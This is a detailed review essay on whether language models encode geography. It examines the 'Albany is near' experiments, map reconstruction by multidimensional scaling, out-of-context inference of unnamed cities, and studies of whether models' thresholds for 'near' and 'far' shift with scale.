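The main weakness of the CC100 check is that it counts every sentence containing both names. "Flights from Albany to Chicago were late" counts as much as "Albany is near Schenectady". If LLaMA had learned to complete "Albany is near" from sentences like the second, the overall count would barely show it. The count is a better guide to what might follow "and", since people write "Albany and Buffalo" for many reasons. Co-occurrence should therefore matter more for "and" even if the model was repeating its training text in both cases.

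Bhandari and colleagues could have run a finer check. They modelled theirs on *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022), which studied how the training text affects the facts a model produces. Besides counting how often two names appeared together, Elazar and colleagues recorded whether the exact sentence they were testing appeared in the training data. For "near", the equivalent check would be to search CC100 for "Albany is near Schenectady" and similar wordings.

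An experiment with artificial text shows how much a plain count can miss. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) invented maps of 20 cities named A to T and wrote texts of 10,000 statements such as "A is near to B". They used "near" for pairs closer than the average distance and "far from" for the rest. In one version, every pair appeared equally often, and in another, closer pairs appeared more often. They then used four standard programs to estimate how similar words are from the words around them, and tried to redraw the maps from the results.

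When closer pairs appeared more often, the redrawn map matched the original significantly in 11 of 12 cases. When every pair appeared equally often, there was never a significant match, although the text still included statements about which cities were near each other. The standard programs had relied on the frequencies and got nothing useful from "near" and "far". Another program, which stored each statement separately and compared cities through their relations to third cities, could recover the maps from the evenly sampled text. Because every pair in that text has the same co-occurrence count, a check like the one with CC100 would find no influence of co-occurrence, even though the program had learned the geography from the text.

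The count also misses indirect evidence. Two small towns may never appear in the same sentence but still appear alongside the same rivers, newspapers and politicians. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to map 50 large US cities from text alone. Using direct co-occurrence in a collection of a trillion words, the correlation between their map and the real one was 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match. With a method that also uses shared neighbouring words, it was between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the newspaper, and each newspaper sample was about 250,000 times smaller than the trillion-word collection. Liétard and colleagues also suggest that language models could get their geography from such indirect patterns.

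*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why indirect evidence is so useful. It assumes that how often two place names co-occur, relative to how common each name is, depends only on the distance between the places. From this it predicts how a model's internal representations of the 48 contiguous states should be arranged. The prediction matched both simple word vectors and a large language model well.

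Karkada and colleagues also deleted the counts of how often months appear together in Wikipedia, and word vectors still arranged the months in a circle in the correct order. The order survived because months still co-occurred with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach". They expect geography to work the same way, which is plausible because so many words are regional, but they didn't test this by deleting co-occurrences between cities. If they are right, controlling for how often Albany and Buffalo share a sentence removes only a small part of the information text contains about the distance between them.

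### What the example pairs may have taught

The prompts may also have taught the model what to do. Bhandari and colleagues ran the test both zero-shot and with three examples, and made each prompt by pairing a random city with the closest other city on their list. A model that sees three pairs of neighbours before "Albany is near" could follow the pattern and name a neighbour without relying on the word "near".

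How serious this is depends on the examples used with the other phrases. The paper describes only one way of choosing pairs and mentions no other for "and" or "far from". If all the prompts used neighbours, the comparison between "near" and "and" is fair, because the examples would be of the same sort and the gap between −0.33 and −0.12 would have to come from the words. The examples might account for some of the −0.12. But the "far from" prompts would then have contained sentences such as "Dallas is far from Fort Worth", which are false by any ordinary standard at this scale, and that would be another reason for a correlation near zero.

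If they instead paired cities at random for "and" and chose distant ones for "far from", the "far from" examples would make sense, but the main comparison would be unreliable. Only the "near" examples would show neighbouring cities, and that difference alone could produce the gap.

The zero-shot results would resolve this, because those prompts contain no pairs. The paper doesn't specify which setting its table of correlations covers. It was probably the three-shot one, since a zero-shot prompt for a given city and phrase has only one wording and couldn't produce ten different prompts.

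### Maps of nearness from word sequences alone

Completing "near" with place names predates today's language models. Bhandari and colleagues cite a study by Derungs and Purves (2016), who used an n-gram service from Microsoft. An n-gram is a short sequence of words, and the service was essentially a table of each sequence's probability, compiled from over 100 billion web pages. Derungs and Purves entered a place name followed by "near", retrieved up to 100 of the most likely next words, and kept those that matched a list of place names. When a word could be the start of a longer name, as "New" is in "New York", they added it to the sequence and searched again.

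This gave them more than 200,000 expressions, which they examined at two scales:

- Between landmarks and other points of interest in the same city, the median distance for "near" was 4 kilometres in New York, 19 in Los Angeles and 25 in San Francisco.
- Between towns and cities across the United States, it was about 250 kilometres.

At both scales, places joined by "near" were further apart than nearest neighbours but closer than random pairs. Derungs and Purves acknowledge that the differences between the three cities are partly due to the size of the area studied. But "near" still meant a shorter distance in New York when they divided by the average distance between random pairs, and they suggest that this is because people there walk more. On their maps, nearness in New York was concentrated in Manhattan, while in Los Angeles it followed the main highways.

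Their data also show the asymmetry between huts and cities. Expressions in which the first place had the smaller population were nearly twice as common as the reverse.

Ambiguous place names were a much bigger problem for Derungs and Purves than for LLaMA. Before they dealt with these names, the distances between US towns looked almost random. They assumed that each name meant the most populous place with that name, gave less weight to names that are also common words, and ended up discarding some 90% of the expressions. The United States has about sixty Springfields, so the population rule must have put some towns in the wrong state. The figure of 250 kilometres is probably too high as a result.

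A table of word sequences contains no coordinates, and nobody would call it aware of geography. Using it to complete phrases ending in "near" still gives places that are closer than chance, because the people who wrote the web pages knew where the places were. LLaMA therefore needs only to have learned how people use "near" to name closer cities after it than after "and".

Part of the disagreement is about the word "awareness". Bhandari and colleagues define it as the degree to which a model captures geographical information and reflects it in the text it produces. By that definition the n-gram table has some awareness too. But they claim more than the experiment supports when they call the awareness "genuine" and say it is not merely a result of patterns in the training data. The service accepted only a few words at a time, and people had to decide which Springfield was meant, whereas LLaMA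 could use the state's name in the prompt to find the right Albany. But using "New York" to predict the next words doesn't require a map either.

### The dispute since 2023

The same argument has continued over the maps that researchers use probes to find inside models. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, argue that language can yield a geographical map without any spatial computation. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test on their world list of places, but replaced the language model's activations with static word vectors, the kind that Word2Vec produces. For names of several words, he averaged the vectors.

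Static vectors explained 50 to 59% of the variation in the places' coordinates, compared with 88 to 91% for Llama-2. Vectors for specific places, rather than just the words in their names, reached 79%. Word associations alone can therefore produce a rough world map. Llama-2's map was still much more accurate. For the places that had their own vectors, its median error was 758 kilometres, compared with 2,448 kilometres using those vectors.

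The most relevant result for "near" is how well each method ordered places within a country, since Bhandari and colleagues' cities were all in one country. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the smallest Llama-2 scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. GloVe, a set of static word vectors, scored 0.06 and 0.05. So within a country, the language model had some information about location that simple word associations lacked, but not much. Barenholtz argues that a successful probe can't show whether a language model has an internal model of the world or a richer set of word associations. He doesn't claim that language models have no internal model of the world.

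Nobody appears to have repeated the "Albany is near" experiment on a model newer than the one it tested, which dates from early 2023. Later papers still cite it for a general conclusion. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) reports that language models correctly placed closer cities after "near" and more distant ones after "far", but does not mention the size of the correlations or the choice of examples.

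In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a design that could help, although they didn't test "near". They trained three recent open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B, on the text of Airbnb listings to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, and left some areas out of the training data. A model could describe a location from the training data purely from recall, but to describe one in an omitted area it had to work something out from the places it had seen.

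Models that received coordinates as ordinary text were the best at recall, but models that received each location as 144 numbers designed to preserve the layout of the city did better in the omitted areas. Before this training, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 had described the locations less accurately than a baseline that picked a listing's description at random.

A similar test of "near" would train a model on text without any sentence that mentions both of two neighbouring towns, then check whether the model still follows one town's name with the other's more often when the word between them is "near" than when it is "and". If it did, it couldn't have copied the pair from a sentence in its training text.

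## Working out where a city is from its distances to others

In their third experiment, Bhandari and colleagues had LLaMA-13B complete sentences such as "The distance in kilometers between Albany, New York and Dallas, Texas is". They then used a separate program to map the cities from the answers, without asking the model for coordinates. They present this as a test of geospatial reasoning, which they define as using geographical knowledge and awareness to make informed decisions.

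The program used multidimensional scaling (MDS), a method that turns a table of pairwise distances into points on a plane. *Learning Effects in Concept Association* (2026) introduces MDS as the reverse of measuring the distances between cities on a map with a ruler, which is much easier than drawing the map from the distances. MDS reproduced the layout of 20 Brazilian state capitals using only the air distances between them, although the result had to be rotated and resized to match a real map.

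### From a table of distances to a place on the map

Bhandari and colleagues used the same 93 US cities as in the "near" experiment. They treated each city in turn as the unknown one and the others as known:

1. Build a table of the distances between every pair of cities, including the unknown one.
2. Use MDS to find a point on a plane for each city, so that the distances between the points match the table as closely as possible.
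3. Find the rotation, scaling and shift that bring the known cities' points closest to their true latitudes and longitudes.
4. Apply the same rotation, scaling and shift to the unknown city's point, and measure how far it lands from the city's true location.

For example, suppose that the positions of cities A, B and C are known and that of D is not. These are the distances in kilometres:

| | A | B | C | D |
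|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 300 | 500 | 400 |
| B | 300 | 0 | 400 | 500 |
| C | 500 | 400 | 0 | 300 |
| D | 400 | 500 | 300 | 0 |

Four points at the corners of a rectangle match this table exactly. MDS finds the rectangle but not which way up it goes, since turning it doesn't change any distances. The true positions of A, B and C settle that. On a map where one unit is 100 kilometres, A is at (3, 0), B at (0, 0) and C at (0, 4):

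| City | Point from MDS (km) | After a quarter turn anticlockwise | After dividing by 100 | After adding (1.5, 2) | True position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−200, −150) | (150, −200) | (1.5, −2) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| B | (−200, 150) | (−150, −200) | (−1.5, −2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C | (200, 150) | (−150, 200) | (−1.5, 2) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| D | (200, −150) | (150, 200) | (1.5, 2) | (3, 4) | unknown |

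The known cities land where they should, so D must be at (3, 4).

With exact distances, we can find D in a shorter way. It is 5 units from B and 4 from A, so *x*² + *y*² = 25 and (*x* − 3)² + *y*² = 16. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 6*x* − 9 = 9, so *x* = 3. Subtracting the equation for C instead gives *y* = 4. But this only works if the distances are in known units. Some of the measures Bhandari and colleagues wanted to compare were counts, which MDS can use because the scaling comes afterwards.

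MDS also works when the distances contradict each other. If a model gave the distance from B to D as 550 kilometres, no four points on a plane would match every distance in the table. MDS would search for the arrangement with the smallest total mismatch, and the one wrong distance would shift all the cities a little.

A mirror image of the correct map fits the distances equally well, and no rotation can undo the reflection. The researchers started MDS with the known cities at their true coordinates and the unknown city at the average of those coordinates, which makes a mirror image unlikely.

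### What the distances from LLaMA achieved

Besides true distances and the distances LLaMA stated, Bhandari and colleagues tried several substitutes for distance. One was how often LLaMA completed a sentence like "Albany, New York is near" with each of the other cities. Another was how often two cities appeared together in the CC100 web text. High counts should mean short distances, so the researchers used 1 divided by the count. For sentences with "far from", they used the count itself.

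They ran the test once with all the cities and once within each of the nine divisions that the US Census Bureau uses, such as New England:

| Source of the distances | Average error, contiguous US (km) | Average error, within divisions (km) |
|---|---|---|
| True distances | 190 | 57 |
| Distances stated by LLaMA-13B | 347 | 177 |
| "near" counts | 751 | 329 |
| "close to" counts | 782 | 324 |
| Co-occurrence | 1,237 | 426 |
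| "and" counts | 1,360 | 454 |
| "far from" counts | 1,383 | 456 |
| Random | 1,440 | 483 |

Across the whole country, the error was 76% below random using LLaMA's stated distances and 48% below random using the "near" counts. Within divisions, these figures fell to 63% and 32%. All the errors were smaller in kilometres, but mainly because a wrong guess can't be as far off in a small region. Relative to chance, LLaMA did worse at shorter distances, which matter most for "near".

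The results in the bottom four rows are similar, probably because of how the fit works. When the points from MDS bear little relation to the real map, the best-fitting scale is small, so the method puts every unknown city near the middle of the known ones.

The "near" counts may contain more information than the figure of 751 kilometres suggests. Taking reciprocals treats a city that LLaMA named 40 times as ten times closer than one it named 4 times, and there is no reason to expect that. The researchers say the counts were sparse, so most pairs probably had a count of zero, which has no reciprocal. They don't explain how they handled those pairs. Nonmetric MDS, which uses only the order of the distances, would have been a fairer test.

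The stated and true distances had a high correlation, 0.92, but correlation is unaffected by a constant error of scale, so a model that doubled every distance would score 1. The map doesn't show such an error either, because step 3 rescales it. Even after the best rescaling, a correlation of 0.92 leaves a typical error of about 39% of the spread in the distances (the square root of 1 − 0.92²). The map can be more accurate than the individual distances because each city's position depends on 92 of them, and some of the errors cancel out.

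### Why true distances still leave an error

Bhandari and colleagues got an error of 190 kilometres using true distances, and they call this the minimum attainable error. Most of it probably comes from their method, which fitted the points directly to latitude and longitude as if a degree were the same length in every direction. At 40 degrees north, a degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres and a degree of longitude about 85, so no single scale is right for both. If the best compromise were 90 kilometres per degree, a city 500 kilometres north of the middle would land more than 100 kilometres too far north.

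The Earth's curvature adds to this. A degree of longitude shrinks from about 101 kilometres in southern Florida to 73 at the Canadian border, and no flat layout can reproduce distances on a sphere exactly. Both problems are smaller in a smaller region, which is consistent with the error falling from 190 to 57 kilometres within divisions. Converting the coordinates to a suitable flat map before the fit would have removed much of the error.

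So 190 kilometres isn't a true minimum, and the paper's maps include a counterexample. The program placed Indianapolis more accurately with LLaMA's distances than with the true ones, presumably because two errors happened to cancel. The true distances worked better for Dallas, and both sets gave close placements for Albany and Havre.

It also means that the 347 kilometres overstates LLaMA's error. If the two sources of error are independent, their squares roughly add, so LLaMA's share would be about √(347² − 190²) ≈ 290 kilometres.

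### Does this show reasoning?

The experiment did not test whether LLaMA could work out a city's location from its distances to others, although Bhandari and colleagues take the results as evidence that language models have geospatial reasoning ability, or at least the potential for it. The prompts gave LLaMA one pair of cities at a time. They never included the table of distances or asked where the unknown city was. MDS and the fitted transformation computed all the positions. The same method would have placed the cities more accurately using distances from a printed mileage chart, which cannot reason.

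LLaMA may have estimated some distances from what it had learned about where the cities are, which would be a kind of inference. The 93 cities make 4,278 pairs, and the training text is unlikely to have stated the distance for every one. The researchers could have checked for this by searching CC100 for stated distances and comparing LLaMA's accuracy on pairs with and without one. The experiment measures how well LLaMA's distances fit together as a map, whereas a test of reasoning would give the model the distances and have it find the city. Masis and O'Connor came closer to this when they had models locate a place from a description and the coordinates of its neighbours.

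### Distances from newer models

Later tests separate knowing where two places are from calculating the distance between them, since a stated distance can depend on both. The best models can now do the calculation accurately. When Truong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the coordinates of two points, its distances were off by an average of 0.1%. Weaker models were much less reliable.

Distances between named places are harder. In *DistRAG*, Schneider, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 for the distances between 20 pairs of Australian towns and cities. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was about 318 kilometres. The error was about 175 kilometres when they asked for the distance from a town to its closest city. Both errors disappeared when the model looked up the distances in a database using queries it wrote itself.

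A third set of questions asked which town is about as far from one place as two others are from each other. GPT-4's error was about 6,400 kilometres, more than the width of Australia. The geocoder used to score these answers, a program that converts place names to coordinates, may have put some of them in the wrong country, since Australia shares names such as Perth and Newcastle with Britain.

*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on questions about places in 201 countries and territories. In one example, a model underestimated the distance between two towns by a factor of about ten. Step-by-step reasoning rarely helped. Even with the relevant facts and a tool for running code, the best model answered only 65.3% of the questions correctly, and the researchers conclude that calculation is the main limitation.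 It is unclear whether this applies to distances, because the questions also covered shapes and grid codes, on which the average score stayed below 30%.

Within a single town, models place things too inaccurately for the distances they give to be useful. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on streets and buildings in West Lafayette, Indiana. GPT-6 Luna answered 3.1% of the questions correctly from memory and 99.3% when it could query a map database. The 3.1% covers seven kinds of question, only one of which asked for a distance. But in a preliminary test with low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash misplaced locations by hundreds of metres to several kilometres. The routes in the main test were 0.8 to 6.4 kilometres long, so an error in position could be as large as the distance itself.

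### Naming an unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi, Betley and colleagues tested language models without using an outside program to draw the map. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, training the finished models further on a small set of new texts. These texts gave facts about places with names such as "City 50337", but never said that City 50337 was Paris. The researchers then asked the models what City 50337 was.

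There were five such cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. A typical text gave the distance between City 50337 and Santiago as 11,800 kilometres. Several precautions made it harder to get the answer by matching patterns:

- Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed one, so that a model couldn't simply name a neighbour.
- The researchers added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred. A model therefore couldn't look for the exact figure in what it had already read.
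- They compared each unnamed city with 500 known ones, choosing countries evenly so that those with many cities didn't dominate.

Of the 5,045 training texts for each unnamed city, almost exactly half gave a compass direction, such as "City 50337 is North of Kinshasa", rather than a distance. The paper's abstract is therefore not quite right to describe the texts as consisting only of distances. The models also saw an instruction explaining that the codes stood for real cities.

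GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. Picking one of the five cities at random would give 20%, but the models weren't given a list. The models could also use what they had worked out to answer other questions about the city. When asked which of five foods was common there, with four of the options from nearby countries, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. GPT-4 did better on these questions, and its typical error on distances to new cities at least 2,000 kilometres away was about 180 kilometres, compared with 283 for GPT-3.5.

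With up to 200 of the texts in its prompt instead of its training data, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline. GPT-4o did better, but still worse than the fine-tuned models. None of the models could reason step by step, so these results don't show how a current reasoning model would do with the same texts in its prompt.

The method worked much less well for cities that aren't famous. When the true city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. Distance can't explain this mistake, because GPT-3.5 could tell Paris from London, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul. It also had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The models seem to have picked a famous city in roughly the right place, which is why the researchers used five large, well-known cities.

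The distances the models gave were also less accurate for cities within 2,000 kilometres. The researchers suggest this is because the training texts contained no short distances. A model could identify Paris and still be wrong about how far it is from Brussels.

### What fine-tuning changes

This is better evidence of inference than the MDS experiment, because the model works out which city a code stands for even though none of the fine-tuning texts link the two. But fine-tuning, an outside procedure, still did part of the work. It repeatedly adjusts the model's values until its distances come out right, much as MDS moves points until they fit a table. Unlike in MDS, the map comes from the model, because treating City 50337 as Paris gets hundreds of distances roughly right at once only if the model already represents Paris's location fairly accurately.

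In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for what changes inside the model by repeating the task with Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. Fine-tuning all its layers failed almost completely, but fine-tuning a single middle layer had some success with Tokyo. In that case, the training did little more than add the same list of numbers to the layer's activations every time. Training such a list directly and adding it only where the city's code appeared also worked.

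Their explanation is that the model already represents the concept it needs, and fine-tuning pushes the activations towards it. This fits the trouble with Ankara, since a famous city is likely to have a stronger representation. But the added numbers didn't resemble the difference between the activations for the code and those for the city's name, as they should have if training simply made the code look like the name. Different training runs also produced different numbers. How such a simple change leads to the right city is still unclear.

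### Learning a map of places the model has never seen

The unnamed cities all appeared in the models' training data. Other researchers have removed that advantage by inventing places or hiding their names.

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, scattered 1,024 invented places over a square 100 kilometres wide. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on sentences giving the distance and direction between pairs of places. After training on 80% of the pairs, it predicted the distances for the rest with an average error of 0.11%, and after training on 40%, the error was 2.63%. A probe could also estimate a place's coordinates from the model's activations with an average error of 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 before training. The researchers kept the test pairs out of the training texts in both directions (A to B and B to A),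 so the model can't have copied those distances and must have combined what it had learned about other pairs.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained models on seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle between three. The 5,075 real cities were identified only by number, and the models never saw their coordinates. When one model learned all seven tasks together, its activations formed a recognisable map of the world.

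Park then added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on their distances. It learned to give those distances but couldn't use the new cities in the other six tasks. When Park trained it on angles instead, it could use them in other tasks. The distance result looks like the opposite of the one in *Connecting the Dots*, where GPT-3.5 was trained on distances and directions and could then answer questions about food. A likely reason is that GPT-3.5 only had to connect a code to a city it already knew, while Park's model had to add a new place to its map.

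Chance may matter as well. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) extended Park's setup to 278 training runs that differed only in the model's random starting values and the order of the data. How well a model generalised after fine-tuning depended on the internal representation it had formed beforehand. Park's comparison of tasks averaged only four runs, so the contrast between distances and angles may be less general than it looks.

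## Whether "near" and "far" shift with scale

A model that knows the distance between two places still has to judge whether that distance counts as near. People change their threshold for "near" with the scale of the scene, and asking a model the same kind of question at two scales can test whether it does the same. A set of thresholds from 2026 appears to contradict a negative result from 2024. But most of the 2026 thresholds are weak evidence of how the models use "close" and "far", so whether models shift their thresholds with scale is still unresolved for small models and almost untested for large ones.

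### A measure of scale adaptation

Suppose that the size of the scene grows from S₁ to S₂ and the threshold goes from T₁ to T₂. One can then measure scale adaptation as

b = ln(T₂ / T₁) / ln(S₂ / S₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the threshold stays the same, b is 0. If it grows in proportion to the scene, b is 1. For example, take someone who calls a bench "near" a fountain up to 200 metres away, in a park one kilometre across. This is the same person's threshold in a country 1,000 kilometres across:

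| b | Threshold in the country |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 m |
| 0.5 | 6.3 km |
| 1 | 200 km |
| 1.2 | about 800 km |

A scene's size can be its width or the typical distance between places in it, as long as both scenes are measured the same way.

There is no reason to expect b to be exactly 1 for people. Derungs and Purves searched web text for "near", and their results allow a very rough estimate. The median distances were 4 kilometres between landmarks in New York, 19 in Los Angeles and about 250 between towns across the United States. If New York is 55 kilometres across, Los Angeles 70 and the country 4,500, then b is about 0.9 when New York is compared with the country and 0.6 when Los Angeles is. These are typical distances, not thresholds, but they suggest that a sensible value of b is below 1.

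A sensible b doesn't guarantee sensible thresholds. A model that called everything in the park near except the farthest corner, and did the same for the country, would have a b of 1. b is meaningless for a model whose answers don't change from "near" to "far" as the distance grows, because that model has no threshold.

### The negative result from 2024

In *Metric Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Sullivan, Schneider and Samet (2024) tested whether language models given contextual reference points would fit "near" and "far" to the appropriate scale. They conclude that the models lack this ability and also report biases in how models answer questions about distance.

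The study built on earlier work suggesting that models attach a spatial meaning to "near" and "far". LLaMA, for example, named closer cities after "Albany is near" than after "Albany and". The two results are compatible. The Albany prompts were all about cities in one country, so a model with a threshold fixed at 200 kilometres would do well on them, but it could not tell which cafés are near a station.

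Schneider, O'Sullivan and Samet have since proposed a way to avoid the problem in *Graph-Enhanced Large Language Models for Spatial Search* (2025). The language model would turn a question into a query, and a separate store of places and distances would answer it. Their examples already specify a distance, such as homes within 10 kilometres of a school or restaurants within half a kilometre of a metro stop. If someone just asks for a restaurant near a metro stop, the model still has to choose what distance counts as near, and the stored distances can't help with that choice.

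### The wrong Champaign

An informal test from the GDELT Project's *Generative AI Experiments* had OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, work out which of several places a name refers to. GPT-4 had to list each place in the sentence "He went to school in Champaign near Plumwood" with its state, coordinates and an explanation. Plumwood is in Ohio, 24 miles from a Champaign in the same state and 276 miles by road from the much better-known Champaign in Illinois. GPT-4 correctly put Plumwood in Ohio but put Champaign in Illinois. Repeating the question or naming Plumwood first didn't change this.

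The word "near" may have had no influence on this result, because GPT-4 usually chose the famous place whatever the context. In the same test, it chose Illinois for a man who "never left Ohio in his life", where no threshold for "near" is involved. It chose Ohio when the text said that he was born and died there and never left, but it returned to Illinois when the same words came after the mention of Champaign. These answers suggest that a preference for the famous place is a simpler explanation than a threshold for "near" that was far too generous for two small places.

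The format of the answer may have contributed to GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 had to give the state and coordinates before the explanation, and because it writes text in order, it couldn't use the explanation to work them out. When asked separately which state Champaign was in, it reasoned that the answer was Ohio. A prompt that told it to think about each place's state corrected its answer about the man who never left Ohio, but not its answer about the one who went to school near Plumwood.

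The Ohio reading was also weak because when GPT-4 chose Ohio, it gave the coordinates of Champaign County, and people seldom say "in Champaign" when they mean a county. The test is good evidence that GPT-4 was sensitive to wording, but with one ambiguous name and a few runs per sentence, it can't show whether the model's threshold moves with scale.

### From English wards to the whole United States

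In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) asked about distance at two scales and published enough figures to calculate b. They tested eight open models from late 2023 to 2025, all small by today's standards, with at most 8 billion parameters: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, three Mistral models and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

The UK questions covered 506 wards, which are small electoral areas, in a part of northern England that includes Prescot, near Liverpool, and Todmorden, in West Yorkshire. Yes/no questions took the form "Is Prescot close to Todmorden?" In a multiple-choice question, the model had to choose which of three wards was close to Todmorden. Other questions used "far" instead of "close". The researchers counted two wards as close if they were no more than 47.76 kilometres apart and as far otherwise, but did not tell the models this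 cutoff. They then generated similar questions for the United States, with a cutoff of 1,636.66 kilometres.

Each boundary is the typical distance between two places in the data. (The paper calls the UK figure a mean in one section and a median in another.) The boundaries have little to do with how people talk. By the US boundary, New York is close to Chicago, about 1,150 kilometres away. *GeoBenchmark* (Abayomi-Alli, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also asked about UK wards, and its team included all three researchers from the two-country study, but it used different boundaries. "Near" meant up to 5 kilometres, "close" 5 to 25, "far" 25 to 80 and "distant" anything beyond. *GeoBenchmark* therefore counted two wards 40 kilometres apart as "far", although the two-country study counted them as "close".

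Since the boundary was arbitrary, Radouane and colleagues also estimated where each model drew its own line. They call this the revealed threshold, because it comes from the model's answers and the model never states it. For yes/no questions, the method works like this:

1. Sort the answers into two piles. A yes to "close" or a no to "far" puts the distance between the two places in the "close" pile. A no to "close" or a yes to "far" puts it in the "far" pile.
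2. Draw a smooth curve for each pile that is high where distances are common and low where they are rare. The technique is called kernel density estimation.
3. Find the distance at which the two curves cross.

If a model uses "close" for short distances and "far" for long ones, the "close" curve is higher on the left and the "far" curve is higher on the right. The point where the curves cross is then a reasonable estimate of the distance at which the model switches from one word to the other.

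Radouane and colleagues don't calculate b, but their thresholds allow it if one takes the two boundaries as the sizes of the scenes. For Llama-3.1-8B,

b = ln(1,824.39 / 16.80) / ln(1,636.66 / 47.76) ≈ 4.69 / 3.53 ≈ 1.33

These are the results for all eight models. The last two columns give the share of yes/no questions each model got right when scored against the researchers' boundary:

| Model | UK threshold (km) | US threshold (km) | b | UK accuracy | US accuracy |
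|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 1,824 | 1.33 | 62.4% | 51.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 20.9 | 1,226 | 1.15 | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 20.8 | 1,035 | 1.11 | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 19.7 | 345 | 0.81 | 50.4% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.4 | 1,293 | 0.94 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.5 | 1,724 | 1.54 | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9 | 1,055 | 1.00 | 55.0% | 50.5% |
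| Qwen3-8B | 31.7 | 1,583 | 1.11 | 54.2% | 51.9% |

The thresholds appear to have grown roughly in proportion to the scale, and in several cases faster, which would contradict O'Sullivan and colleagues. But the accuracy columns give reason to doubt this result, because guessing yes or no at random would be right 50% of the time.

### Why the thresholds move anyway

Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, is the clearest example of the problem. Its b of 0.94 looks like almost perfect proportional adaptation, but it answered at chance in both countries. Its consistency, the share of questions it got right both as asked and with the relation reversed, was 0.1% in the UK.

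The accuracy and consistency together show that the model gave the same answer to "Is X close to Y?" and "Is X far from Y?" almost every time. Exactly one of those answers is correct, so it got half of them right. Because the answers matched, nearly every distance counted as both near and far, and the two curves were almost identical. The point where they crossed depended on a few stray answers.

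A crossing like this still moves with the scale, because the curves can only cross within the range of distances in the data. The UK distances are typically tens of kilometres and the US ones typically more than a thousand, so even arbitrary crossings will differ greatly between the two countries. If each crossing is within a factor of two of the researchers' boundary, b must be between about 0.6 and 1.4, and seven of the eight models are in that range. A model with no threshold at all would therefore be expected to have a b close to 1.

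To tell whether a model has a threshold, one can check whether it calls nearby places close more often than distant ones. The researchers' boundary splits the pairs of places roughly in half. Suppose that a model treats the nearer half as close a fraction *p* of the time and the farther half a fraction *q* of the time. Then

accuracy = ½*p* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½ + ½(*p* − *q*)

So an accuracy of 50% means that the model treated both halves as close equally often. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between *p* and *q* was about 25 percentage points in the UK but only 3 in the United States. The model had something like a threshold for English wards, but the 1,824-kilometre threshold comes from answers that hardly depended on distance. Even when scored against that threshold, only 48.8% of its answers were right, so its b of 1.33 does not show that it adapted too much.

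The two larger Qwen models followed the same pattern more weakly, with differences of 8 to 10 points in the UK and 1 to 4 in the United States. The three Mistral models scored close to 50% in both countries. A model that used 20 kilometres as its boundary would score higher than that in the UK, even when tested against a boundary of 47.76 kilometres, because it would be wrong only about pairs whose distance falls between the two.

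When Radouane and colleagues rescored the answers against each model's own threshold, accuracy usually rose. It rose most for Mistral-7B-v0.3 in the United States, from 49.2% to 80.0% with a threshold of 345 kilometres. But lowering the boundary to 345 kilometres also makes "far" the right answer for most pairs of US places. A model that called every pair far would score 50% with the original boundary and much more with the new one. The 80% therefore doesn't show that Mistral-7B-v0.3 draws the line at 345 kilometres, or that distance affected its answers at all. Distance may still have had some effect on its answers, since scoring against the original boundary could miss a model that treated only the very nearest places differently.

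Radouane and colleagues also conclude that the two smallest Qwen models lose their grasp of distance at a continental scale. The accuracies don't support this, because both were already at chance in the UK. The models that did lose accuracy between the UK and the United States were Llama-3.1-8B and the two larger Qwens. (The paper's text and its table disagree about some of the gains from rescoring. For Qwen3-4B in the United States, the text has 6.1 points and the table 9.5.)

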